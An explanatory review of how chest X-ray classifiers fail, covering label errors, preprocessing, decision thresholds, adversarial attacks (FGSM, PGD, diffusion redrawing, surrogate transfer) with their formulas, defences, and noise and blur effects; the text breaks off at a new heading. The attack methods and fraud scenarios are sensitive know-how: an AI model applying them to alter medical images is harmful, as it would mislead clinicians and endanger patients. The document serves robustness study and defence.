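# Input fragility in chest X-ray classifiers: small image changes, new hospitals and confidence that does not reveal errors

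## How a chest X-ray classifier produces a probability and a decision

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that takes a chest radiograph and returns a probability for each finding on a fixed list, such as pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Developers propose such software for triage, screening, and ruling out disease so that radiologists can spend less time on normal images. On images that resemble its training data, a good classifier ranks most patients with a finding above most patients without it. But its output can also change for reasons unrelated to the patient's lungs or heart, such as file compression, image rotation, a different hospital or a visible chest drain. The probability is often as close to 0 or 1 when the classifier is wrong as when it is right. All of these failures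 act through the same few arithmetic steps that turn the X-ray detector's signal into a label of "present" or "absent".

### The datasets and their labels

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Because radiologists' time is expensive, four of the five public datasets that recur in this field took most of their labels from radiologists' existing written reports, usually using software that processed only the text, not the images.

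| Dataset | Hospital | Images | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | Text mining of reports |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 224,316 | Rule-based software on reports; radiologists for the small validation and test sets |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 377,110 | Two rule-based programs on reports |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante | 160,868 | Physicians for 27% of reports, a neural network for the rest |
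| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Hanoi | 18,000 | Radiologists looking at the images |

*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) introduced the collection that later grew into ChestX-ray14. Its labels came from software that searched radiology reports for disease names and discarded mentions that the radiologist had negated or hedged. On about 2,400 reports from another source that human annotators had also labelled, the software found 91% of the annotators' labels, and 90% of the labels it assigned were correct. For pneumonia, a third of the labels it assigned were wrong.

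Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, preserved the uncertainty expressed in radiology reports. Their rules label each finding as positive, negative or uncertain, or leave it blank if the report doesn't mention it. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), uncertain labels outnumber positive ones almost two to one, so anyone who trains on CheXpert has to decide how to treat the uncertain labels. For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran both the CheXpert rules and a second program and recorded where the two disagreed. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, had physicians label some of the reports by hand, then trained a network on those to label the rest.

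The exception is *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020), for which three radiologists read each training image separately and without clinical information. For the 3,000 test images, two radiologists with more experience then reviewed the three readings and settled the disagreements.

The mined labels contain many errors. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in each set. The sample drew equally from six categories, so troublesome labels such as pneumonia had more weight than in the full datasets, and the radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. Even so, in most cases where a radiologist disputed a label, the original report supported the radiologist.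 In one case, the software had turned "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" into a positive label for pneumonia.

### From the detector to the network

When a patient with a pleural effusion has a chest X-ray, the hospital stores the image in DICOM, the standard medical file format, which holds the detector's readings and technical details of the exposure. These files contain far more image data than the network receives. The median training image in VinDr-CXR measures 2,788 by 2,446 pixels, or 6.8 million in all, and the raw files behind MIMIC-CXR allow 16 bits per pixel, enough for 65,536 shades.

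Preparing a radiograph for a classifier first removes some of its shades of grey. Johnson and colleagues subtracted the lowest value in each image, divided by the highest remaining value and scaled the result to the range 0 to 255, which fits in 8 bits. They inverted the image if the file's header showed that its brightness scale was reversed. They then applied histogram equalisation, which raises the contrast by spreading out the pixel values until all 256 shades occur about equally often, and saved the image as a JPEG. Wang and colleagues instead used the brightness window in the DICOM header and shrank the image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Bustos and colleagues also used the header's window when there was one, but kept the image at full size. These three procedures would turn the same radiograph into three different sets of grey values.

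The next step is to shrink the image. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, an early and much-copied classifier, reduced every image to 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, each pixel replaces about 136 pixels of the median VinDr-CXR image. Irvin and colleagues used 320 by 320. *TorchXRayVision* (2021) describes an open-source library that processes many public datasets in the same way. The example code in the library's documentation rescales the 8-bit values, merges the colour channels into one, crops to the centre and shrinks the image to 224 by 224. Some clinical products keep more detail. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) tested a product at a Munich university hospital that uses images of 1,025 by 1,025 pixels. Rafferty and Rajan warn that shrinking can obscure small nodules and fine markings in the lung.

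CheXNet is a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers. Each layer computes patterns from the output of earlier layers. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly each learned pattern occurs in each part of the image. The network averages each map, then computes a raw score, or logit, for each finding by multiplying the averages by that finding's weights and adding the results. All the findings use the same feature maps, so an image change that alters one map can change several logits.

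### From the logit to a decision

The sigmoid function turns a logit z into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Read backwards, the logit is the logarithm of the odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)). A decision threshold t then turns the probability into an answer: the system reports the finding as present if p is above t. The threshold has a logit of its own, z_t = ln(t / (1 − t)), and the margin is the distance between the two:

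margin = |z − z_t|

Confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p.

Suppose the radiograph with the effusion gets a logit of 2. Then p = 1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, whose logit is 0, the system reports an effusion with a confidence of 0.88 and a margin of 2. If a change in the file lowers the logit by 2.1, to −0.1, the probability falls to 0.48 and the system reports "no effusion". Any drop of more than 2 in the logit changes the decision in this way, whatever its cause.

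Each finding has its own sigmoid because findings occur together. A classifier of animal photographs can make its probabilities add up to 1, since the animal is either a cat or a dog, but a patient in heart failure may well have an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and an effusion on both sides. Strick, Garcia Padilla and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Source Reproduction and Enhancement of CheXNet for Chest X-ray Disease Classification*, counted 836 different combinations of labels in ChestX-ray14. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore trained CheXNet on 14 yes-or-no questions, adding up one penalty for each, where y is 1 if the label is positive and 0 if it is not:

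penalty = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

The total is smallest when p matches how often the finding occurs among images that the network represents similarly. An image with no findings has 14 low probabilities.

That penalty also explains why 0.5 is often a poor threshold. If one image in fifty shows a hernia, there will be few images for which half of all similar-looking images show one. The settings file of one TorchXRayVision classifier, trained on a pool of public datasets, lists an operating threshold for each of 18 findings. The highest is 0.20, for lung opacity. Others include 0.10 for effusion, 0.0098 for pneumothorax and 0.002 for emphysema (damaged, over-inflated lung).

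A low threshold also makes sense when a missed finding does more harm than a false alarm. If it does k times as much harm, and the probabilities are accurate, the threshold that minimises harm is 1 / (1 + k). A threshold of 0.0098 suits someone who considers a missed pneumothorax about a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, though the developers may have used another rule. The same file holds a second list of thresholds, named for a precision of 80%, in which the pneumothorax threshold is 0.65, more than 5 logits higher.

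With thresholds this low, confidence can be high even when the margin is small. A pneumothorax probability of 0.02 counts as "present" against a threshold of 0.0098, with a margin of only 0.7 logits. The confidence formula still gives 0.98 because 0.02 is far from 0.5, but that is confidence in "absent", the opposite of the answer the system reports.

### Measuring decisions and measuring rank

Three measures describe decisions at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of images with the finding that the system reports as positive. Specificity is the share of images without the finding that it reports as negative. Precision is the share of positive reports that are correct, and it depends on how common the finding is. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and it is zero if the system detects no true cases.

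AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a random positive image scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers like it for comparing networks, but it doesn't measure whether a threshold is in the right place. Strick and colleagues' replica of CheXNet had an average AUROC of 0.79 but an average F1 of only 0.08 with a threshold of 0.5 for every condition. For hernia, the AUROC was 0.925 and the F1 was zero, because the network ranked the hernia images very well but scored none of them above the threshold. Strick and colleagues call 0.5 "likely too high".

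The same problem occurs in clinical software. Rudolph and colleagues kept the network the same and compared the vendor's thresholds with thresholds tuned to their own hospital's patients. For effusions in outpatients, a lower threshold raised sensitivity from 46.8% to 87.2%. It also raised the share of images with an alert from 10.6% to 44.0%, although only about 23.5% of outpatients had an effusion. For nodules in inpatients, raising the vendor's threshold increased accuracy from 69.5% to 82.5% with no loss of sensitivity.

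A well-chosen threshold can also stop working if the model's scores shift. Suppose every effusion logit rises by 3, perhaps because a new machine renders the images differently. AUROC stays the same because the ranking of the images doesn't change. But a healthy chest that used to score −2, a probability of 0.12, now scores 1, a probability of 0.73, and the system reports an effusion.

Rafferty and Rajan found something very close to this. They trained a ResNet101 network on ChestX-ray14, chose the thresholds on held-out images from the same dataset, and then applied both unchanged to PadChest. AUROC, averaged over six labels, fell only slightly, from 0.913 to 0.895, but specificity fell from 0.842 to 0.089, so the system raised a false alarm on about nine in ten of the images that lacked the finding. This pair of datasets is unusual, because in most of their other pairings the ranking deteriorated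 as well.

Even a well-chosen threshold produces many false alarms. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, ran ten classifiers on 12 datasets from six countries and compared the nine that give continuous scores at thresholds where each caught 95% of cases. The best specificity was 0.37, and the leading models had a precision of about 0.19, so about four in five alerts were false. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the finding, a classifier with 95% sensitivity and a specificity of 0.37 flags 95 of them, along with 567 of the 900 patients who don't have it. Xu and colleagues left it to later studies to test whether one fixed threshold works across hospitals.

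### Three sources of fragility, and silent errors

The logit can move for three kinds of reason, and each calls for a different experiment.

Compression, noise, a small rotation or a pattern computed to mislead the network can change an image without any change in the patient. A researcher can run the classifier on both versions. If the answers differ, one of them must be wrong, and the researcher can tell this without a label.

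When the images come from another hospital, the machines, the conversion to greyscale, the mix of patients, the way staff position them and the habits of the radiologists who wrote the reports all change at once. There is no second version of each image to compare, so researchers measure error rates over whole groups of patients. Positioning matters because the heart looks larger when the X-rays enter from the front, as they do for patients who cannot leave their beds. Bustos and colleagues warn that a network trained on few such images may report cardiomegaly where there is none.

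Or the network may rely on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but isn't evidence of it. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a network can score well by detecting drains. The developers of the system in Munich added hand-annotated images of patients lying down to their training data partly to reduce this known error. A shortcut may do no visible harm until the classifier is used on patients for whom the association fails, such as those with an untreated pneumothorax. Shortcuts are therefore also one cause of failure at a new hospital.

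Whichever of these sources an error comes from, it matters most when it is silent, meaning that the wrong output has as high a confidence as correct outputs. In the effusion example, a shift of −2.1 logits left a probability of 0.48, so a rule that refers uncertain cases to a radiologist would have caught the error. A shift of −4 would take the logit from 2 to −2 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.12. The confidence would still be 0.88, so the same rule would miss the error. With a low decision threshold, even a modest shift can cause a silent error. If the pneumothorax probability falls from 0.02 to 0.005, a shift of −1.4 logits, the report changes from "present" to "absent" and the confidence rises from 0.98 to 0.995.

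## Perturbations computed to change the diagnosis

An adversarial perturbation is a small image change computed to make a particular classifier give a wrong answer. It usually alters each pixel by a few shades of grey at most, so a radiologist is unlikely to notice it. Yet it can reverse the classifier's answer and increase its confidence.

### Why an invisible change can move the logit far

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known explanation, which needs only a linear model. Suppose a classifier computes the logit for effusion by multiplying each pixel's value, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a weight and adding the results. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, each with its own weight. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average absolute value is 0.02. The smallest change an 8-bit file can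 record is one shade of grey, or 1/255 of the range, which no one reading the X-ray would see.

To hide an effusion, an attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by one shade and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by one shade. Each change lowers the logit slightly, and none of them cancel out:

shift = (1/255) × 0.02 × 50,176 ≈ 3.9

The radiograph's logit falls from 2 to −1.9, and its predicted probability of effusion falls from 0.88 to 0.13. The system now reports "no effusion" with a confidence of 0.87, nearly the same as its earlier confidence in the correct answer.

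Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets one shade lighter or darker. About half the changes raise the logit and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. If all the weights are the same size, the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of pixels:

shift ≈ (1/255) × 0.02 × √50,176 ≈ 0.02

Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but the computed one is 224 times as strong because its pattern lines up better with the weights.

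Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested this on networks trained on ChestX-ray14. Their perturbations cut the average AUROC from 0.75 to between 0.55 and 0.57. When they moved the same pixel changes to random positions in the image, the AUROC stayed at 0.75.

A deep network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves much like a weighted sum over short distances because designers build it from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. That claim is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the output of the networks it examined was less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The worked example shows how tiny changes can add up, but it can't predict the exact shift in a DenseNet.

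### Two standard methods, and why the wrong answer is confident

In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. For each pixel, it measures how fast the training penalty would rise if that pixel became brighter. An attacker uses the same calculation as training but adjusts the image instead of the network's weights.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step. If x is the image, y the correct label, L the penalty and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel, then

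x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, so every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y)) )

The clip operation pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. PGD usually starts from a random point within that limit. Recomputing the gradient helps because the best direction changes as the image changes. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked a pneumothorax classifier with both methods at an ε of only 0.3/255. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 16.3%, and 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 0.56%.

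Both methods are designed to maximize the penalty, which is why the wrong answers tend to be confident. For an image with the finding, the penalty is −ln p, which is 0.13 at a logit of 2, 0.69 at the threshold of 0, and 4.02 at −4. Because the penalty keeps growing below the threshold, PGD keeps lowering the logit until it runs out of steps or reaches the pixel limit.

A network's confidence after an attack depends on the attack's goal. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018) searched for the smallest perturbation that would change each answer. After their successful attacks on diseased images, the networks gave probabilities between about 0.50 and 0.55. A rule that sends uncertain cases to a radiologist would catch those errors, but an attacker who knew about the rule could keep altering the image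 until the network was confident in the wrong answer.

### The first attacks on chest X-ray classifiers

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trained a ResNet-50 network to separate ChestX-ray14 images labelled as pneumothorax from images labelled as having no finding. On unaltered images, the network had an AUROC of 0.937, an accuracy of 94.9% and an average confidence of 96.1%. On images perturbed with 20 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 0% and its average confidence was 100%.

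That was a white-box attack, meaning the attacker had the network's weights and could compute its gradient directly. Finlayson and colleagues also tried a black-box attack, in which the attacker doesn't have the weights. They trained a second network of the same design, computed the perturbations on it and gave the altered images to the original classifier. Accuracy fell to 15.1%, with an average confidence of 92.6%.

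They also made a visible patch that anyone could paste onto any image. In the white-box test, the patch reduced accuracy to 0% as well. As a control, they made patches from the real radiographs that the network scored most strongly for the wrong answer. The control patches left accuracy at 92.1%, although the AUROC fell to 0.539.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues compared ten attack methods on two larger networks, using 200 test images and the simpler task of deciding whether disease was present. The networks classified 70% to 73% of the unaltered images correctly. All five gradient-based methods reduced accuracy to 1% or less when the attacker had the network's weights, and to between 43% and 59% when the perturbations were computed on the other network. A method that changes a single pixel failed on every image. The researchers attributed this to X-rays being grey instead of coloured. The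 linear example suggests another reason, since turning one pixel from black to white would move the logit by only 0.02.

### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

Ma and colleagues argued that medical images are more vulnerable to these attacks than photographs. Their pneumothorax classifier fell from 94.0% accuracy to 0% when PGD could change each pixel by up to 1/255, whereas attacks on photographs often need more than 8/255. One reason they gave is that biological texture fills much of a medical image, so a large area influences the output. The other is that developers borrow networks designed for sorting photographs into many categories, which are more complex than a yes-or-no medical question needs. When they plotted the error penalty (loss) around individual images, it rose far more steeply for medical images than for photographs.

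The two figures aren't directly comparable, though. The 8/255 figure came from targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong category. Ma and colleagues' attacks only had to produce an error, and with two classes only one error is possible. Their classifier was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.61 before any attack, so its 94% accuracy probably came mostly from labelling nearly every image normal. The 0.3/255 attack could work only on values fed directly into the network, because an 8-bit file would round a change of 0.3 grey levels back to the original value.

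Bortsova and colleagues objected on different grounds. They thought an attacker without access to the weights was more realistic, and in that setting the perturbations became visible before they impaired the classifier much. At an ε of about two and a half shades of grey, they could see a subtle disturbance in chest X-rays but almost none in photographs of the retina. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) concluded in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* that robustness is harder to evaluate than earlier studies had claimed, and that results vary with the dataset, the network and the measure.

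An attacker who has the weights of an ordinary chest X-ray classifier can make it give a wrong diagnosis by changing the image too slightly for anyone to see. It is still unclear whether photograph classifiers would be more robust under the same conditions.

### How much the attacker needs to know

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, can alter and knows. Bortsova and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants any wrong answer, can subtly change the images at the time of use, and can neither see the weights nor test images on the system. Such an attacker has to train a stand-in network, called a surrogate, and hope that the target shares its weaknesses.

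The table shows how well this worked on ChestX-ray14 when neither network had any earlier training. Without an attack, the target's AUROC was 0.75.

| Surrogate's training images | Same design as target | Different design |
|---|---|---|
| The same images as the target | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| A separate set of similar size | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Half of that separate set | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Even the separate images came from the same hospital and had the same kind of labels. A real attacker might have to use images from elsewhere, which would probably weaken the attack further.

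Many developers start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because this often improves accuracy, but it also helps attackers. When the target and the surrogate both started that way and shared a design and training images, the attack lowered the target's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.31. With different designs, AUROC still fell to 0.50. Bortsova and colleagues think the shared starting point gives the two networks similar decision boundaries. The attack barely affected targets trained from scratch on only about 4,000 images, lowering AUROC from 0.64 to 0.63, but these targets were already poor classifiers.

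Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found stronger transfer on CheXpert. Perturbations computed on a DenseNet-121 cut that network's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.03 and lowered the AUROC of three other networks to between 0.28 and 0.45. But they used an ε of 0.3, many times larger than in the other studies, and a radiologist would be unlikely to miss a change of that size.

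### Redrawing the radiograph with a diffusion model

FGSM and PGD add a pattern to the existing pixels. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) instead redrew the whole image with Stable Diffusion, which generates images by removing noise, guided by a text prompt.

An encoder compresses the radiograph into a smaller grid of numbers, and the method adds noise to that grid. The diffusion model then estimates the noise, guided by a short prompt about a chest X-ray, and subtracts it. A decoder turns the result back into an image. The prompt contains a placeholder word with no fixed meaning. The attack adjusts how the text encoder represents the prompt until the classifier misclassifies the redrawn image, without changing the diffusion model or the classifier. If several versions succeed, the method keeps the one closest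 to the original.

Pal and colleagues attacked three types of network on two tasks: detecting atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and labelling 15 categories at once. In the second task, an attack succeeded only if the score for every finding in the original labels fell below its decision threshold.

| Network | AUROC for atelectasis, before and after | AUROC for 15 labels, before and after |
|---|---|---|
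| DenseNet | 0.79 → 0.39 | 0.83 → 0.49 |
| ResNet | 0.76 → 0.56 | 0.78 → 0.45 |
| EfficientNet | 0.68 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.44 |

A clinician who compared the images before and after the attack gave the same interpretation for 95.9% of the atelectasis images and 73.8% of the images with several findings.

The remaining images in the harder task, about a quarter of them, are a problem for the study's main claim. If the clinician also sees something different after the attack, the redrawing may have removed or added signs of disease, and a classifier that changes its answer may be right to do so. The AUROC calculation would still count the new answer as wrong, because it uses the original labels. This could happen because the method rewards images in which the finding is no longer detected, and a diffusion model can produce such images by erasing the finding.

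Ordinary inconsistency could also explain the changed readings. A person who reads the same radiograph twice doesn't always reach the same conclusion, and an image with several findings offers more chances to differ. If each finding had a 4.1% chance of a changed reading, as in the atelectasis task, about seven independent findings per image would produce a change in a quarter of the images. To tell the two explanations apart, the clinician would have to read some unaltered images twice. Pal and colleagues used one clinician, did not state how many images the clinician read, and called for a larger evaluation with several radiologists.

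The study also doesn't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of redrawing the image. Compressing an image, adding noise and reconstructing it can blur fine detail even with an ordinary prompt, and that alone might lower a classifier's AUROC. The study lacks a control that passes every image through the same steps without adjusting the text encoder, then runs the classifier. This control would serve the same purpose as Bortsova and colleagues' shuffled perturbations.

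Lost detail alone can't explain AUROCs of 0.39 and 0.40, because it pushes the AUROC towards 0.5, while these values mean that the ranking has partly reversed. For atelectasis, the attack therefore very likely affected the DenseNet and the EfficientNet beyond removing detail. The ResNet's 0.56 and the results for 15 labels are all close to 0.5, so they are much harder to interpret.

Pal and colleagues also concluded that their method did more damage than FGSM, PGD or a third standard attack. But their version of PGD was surprisingly weak. It lowered the ResNet's AUROC for atelectasis only from 0.76 to 0.75, whereas Finlayson and colleagues' PGD lowered a ResNet-50's AUROC to 0.000. Pal and colleagues' own method didn't always succeed either. If every attack in the atelectasis task had worked, all the diseased images would have scored below all the healthy ones, and the AUROC would have been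 0.

The study adds a different kind of image change, one that looks like a plausible radiograph instead of faint static. *CoRPA* (2025) describes another attack of this kind, which alters clinical concepts taken from a radiology report and generates an image to match. The closer an attack comes to editing the clinical content, the more important it is for radiologists to confirm that the correct diagnosis hasn't changed.

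### An audit of a COVID-19 classifier

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) wrote *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* with primary health centres in Nigeria in mind, where software may have to make up for a shortage of specialists. They trained a DenseNet-121 to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal chests, then attacked it with a one-step gradient method. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% at a perturbation size (ε) of 0.021, and to 34.7%, about the same as guessing, at 0.3.

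The audit was small, with 600 training images and 150 test images, so the true value behind the measured 62.0% could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 70%. The result probably also makes the classifier look more robust than it is, since PGD with several steps would have caused more errors.

Gabriel and Yusuf also argued that scanner calibration, JPEG compression and faulty transmission cause changes of similar size, so clinical systems may already be at risk in routine use. Their experiment doesn't support this. It had no random-noise control, and both the linear example and the shuffling test show that the size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect. Ordinary image changes can cause errors too, but measuring how often requires experiments with those changes.

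### Would anyone do this in a hospital?

The obvious objection is that nobody would attack a hospital this way, because an attacker would need a way to alter images inside its systems and either the vendor's weights or a good surrogate model. Someone with that much access could instead swap in another patient's radiograph or falsify the paperwork. Researchers ran all the experiments described here on their own networks, and none involved an attack on a working hospital system.

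Finlayson and colleagues replied that the people with a motive are often already inside the healthcare system. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. A positive chest X-ray can justify a CT scan, a biopsy or surgery, all of which pay better than the X-ray. If insurers start to require an algorithm's confirmation before they pay, a dishonest clinic would gain from controlling the algorithm's answer. An insurer could gain from pushing borderline cases toward a negative result. A company testing a cancer drug could alter chest scans so that software measured a better response to treatment.

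They also answered the point about swapping images. A radiograph is nearly as individual as a fingerprint, so an insurer could compare it with the patient's earlier images and detect a substitute. A perturbed image still shows the right patient. If the attacker picks borderline cases, even an expert who reviews the image may not be able to say that the software was wrong. But a fraudster has other options, such as generating visibly altered medical images that mislead the doctor as well as the software, as *Jekyll* (2021) proposes.

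Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. An attacker could use such images to train a surrogate model, though being able to read them doesn't mean being able to change images on their way to a classifier. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to take precautions if users might have a reason to manipulate the output and could alter the input unnoticed.

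These scenarios depend on payers, regulators or clinics acting on the software's output without a radiologist's independent reading. Where a radiologist reads every image, an invisible perturbation changes only the software's output, though it could still move an urgent case down the reading queue.

The other reply applies even if there is no attacker. If a faint pattern with no anatomical meaning can move a logit by 4, the network's decisions depend partly on features that no radiologist would accept as evidence. Developers can use this as a stress test before a product reaches patients, and Pal and colleagues recommend their method for that purpose. This worst case shows that a large margin doesn't guarantee a stable answer, but it doesn't show how often the answer will change in everyday use.

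### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the network on attacked images with their correct labels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) expresses this as two nested problems. For each training image, find the perturbation δ, no larger than ε at any pixel, that makes the penalty worst. Then choose the network's weights θ to make the average of those worst penalties as small as possible:

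min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximately solves the inner problem. Using it in training takes much more computation, because ten PGD steps need ten extra gradient calculations each time the network trains on an image.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version of adversarial training that takes less computation, using FGSM on handwritten digits. It reduced the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%, because random noise almost never points in the harmful direction. When the adversarially trained model still misclassified an attacked image, its average confidence was 81.4%.

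Rao and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on a mixture of clean chest X-rays from CheXpert and X-rays attacked by PGD with an ε of 4/255. Its AUROC on clean images was 0.876, only slightly below the ordinary network's 0.878. Its AUROC stayed above 0.80 under five kinds of attack, but dropped sharply when the perturbations were larger than those in the training data.

Pal and colleagues saw much less benefit from adversarial training. When attacked images made up 75% of the training, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.60 under PGD and from 0.44 to 0.54 under the diffusion attack. The same type of network scored 0.80 on clean images. A defence built around small pixel changes may offer little protection against redrawn images. However, the weak performance against PGD suggests that their training may also have been less effective than Rao and colleagues'.

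Outside chest radiography, results also vary with the task. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) studies software for detecting faint objects in scans of a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient. Adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate from nearly 50% to 7% with no loss of performance. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) tests medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. It reports that their accuracy under PGD fell to about 25% after ordinary fine-tuning and was far higher after adversarial fine-tuning.

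### Cleaning the image, spotting the attack and securing the file

Preprocessing defences alter the image before it reaches the network, to disrupt the perturbation. They need no retraining, but they can also remove diagnostic detail. Rao and colleagues tested pixel deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with their neighbours and then smooths the image. AUROC under attack stayed at about 0.69 even for larger perturbations. But the defence lowered AUROC on clean images from 0.88 to 0.70, so every patient would get a worse reading to guard against a rare attack. Combining pixel deflection with adversarial training worked better than adversarial training alone once ε exceeded about 0.03.

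Simple smoothing did even less. Pal and colleagues found that blurring raised AUROC under the diffusion attack from 0.444 to 0.458, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.465. In Gabriel and Yusuf's audit, blurring cut accuracy on attacked images from 61.3% to 34.7%. The blur itself may have caused most of that loss, but they didn't report how the network performed on blurred clean images. Taking a majority vote over five flipped or shifted copies of each image, a form of test-time augmentation, raised accuracy to 72.7%.

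Another option is to detect attacked images and withhold the output. Ma and colleagues trained simple detectors on the values in one of the network's last layers, and these separated attacked chest X-rays from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.99. Other detectors perturb the image again and measure how the output changes. But Ma and colleagues did not design their attacks to avoid detection, and Bortsova and colleagues warn that attackers who know about a defence can often get around it.

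Bortsova and colleagues therefore also recommend making the target system harder to imitate by using private training data and less common designs, and keeping the details of both confidential. They accept that this may reduce accuracy somewhat, and they don't want developers to hide how they tested the system.

Finlayson and colleagues favour protecting the image file. When an X-ray machine captures an image, it could store a hash, a short code computed from the pixel values. After any later change to the pixels, the image would no longer match its hash. This wouldn't alter the classifier or its accuracy, but hospitals and manufacturers would have to agree on a common system. It also can't detect interference before the machine records the image, such as a patch stuck to the lens of a retinal camera.

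## Ordinary image changes: noise, blur, compression, rotation and contrast

A radiograph can change unintentionally before it reaches the classifier. The exposure may be low, the patient may move, and software may compress, shrink or brighten the file. These changes don't target the network's weights, so each usually does less harm than a computed perturbation of the same size, but they are often much larger and occur in routine work. In *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues (2025) quickly checked images from MIMIC-CXR for flaws such as poor positioning or cropped anatomy. They found flaws in 15 of 100 images taken with the X-rays entering from the back, and in 52 of 100 taken with the X-rays entering from the front, as is often done for patients too ill to stand.

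### What each change does to the pixels

An X-ray detector counts photons. If N photons reach a pixel on average, the count varies by about √N, so a lower dose gives a grainier image. Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, simulated this with a severity s that sets the number of photons:

N = 1,000 / s²  and  standard deviation of the noise = √(I / N)

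Here I is the pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1. For a mid-grey pixel, 1,000 photons (a realistic low dose) give noise of about 6 of the 255 shades, and 10 photons give about 57. The detector's electronics add a second kind of noise. It is the same size everywhere, so it does the most damage where the signal is faint.

Random noise partly cancels out across pixels, but strong enough noise can still change a classifier's output. In the linear classifier from the previous section, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 26 shades, would typically move the logit by 0.1 × 0.02 × √50,176 ≈ 0.45.

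Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and motion blur averages along the direction of movement. A broad shadow such as an effusion changes little, but the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung may fade. Lossy compression and shrinking the image also remove fine detail first.

Brightness and contrast settings change all the pixels together. If m is the image's average brightness, a brightness factor b and a contrast factor c give

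x′ = b·x  and  x′ = m + c·(x − m)

Software usually cuts off any value above 1, so at b = 2.2 every pixel that started above 0.45 becomes pure white and the detail there is lost. Darkening to b = 0.3 squeezes the image into fewer shades but keeps lighter areas lighter than darker ones. An inverted grey scale, x′ = 1 − x, appears when software ignores the header field that gives the direction of the scale. It turns the lungs white and the bones black.

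Rotating an X-ray image by a few degrees moves the anatomy and blurs it slightly. When a patient turns in front of the detector, different structures overlap. Software can't recreate this change in overlap from a flat image, so the usual rotation test doesn't cover it.

### How a stress test works, and why its measures disagree

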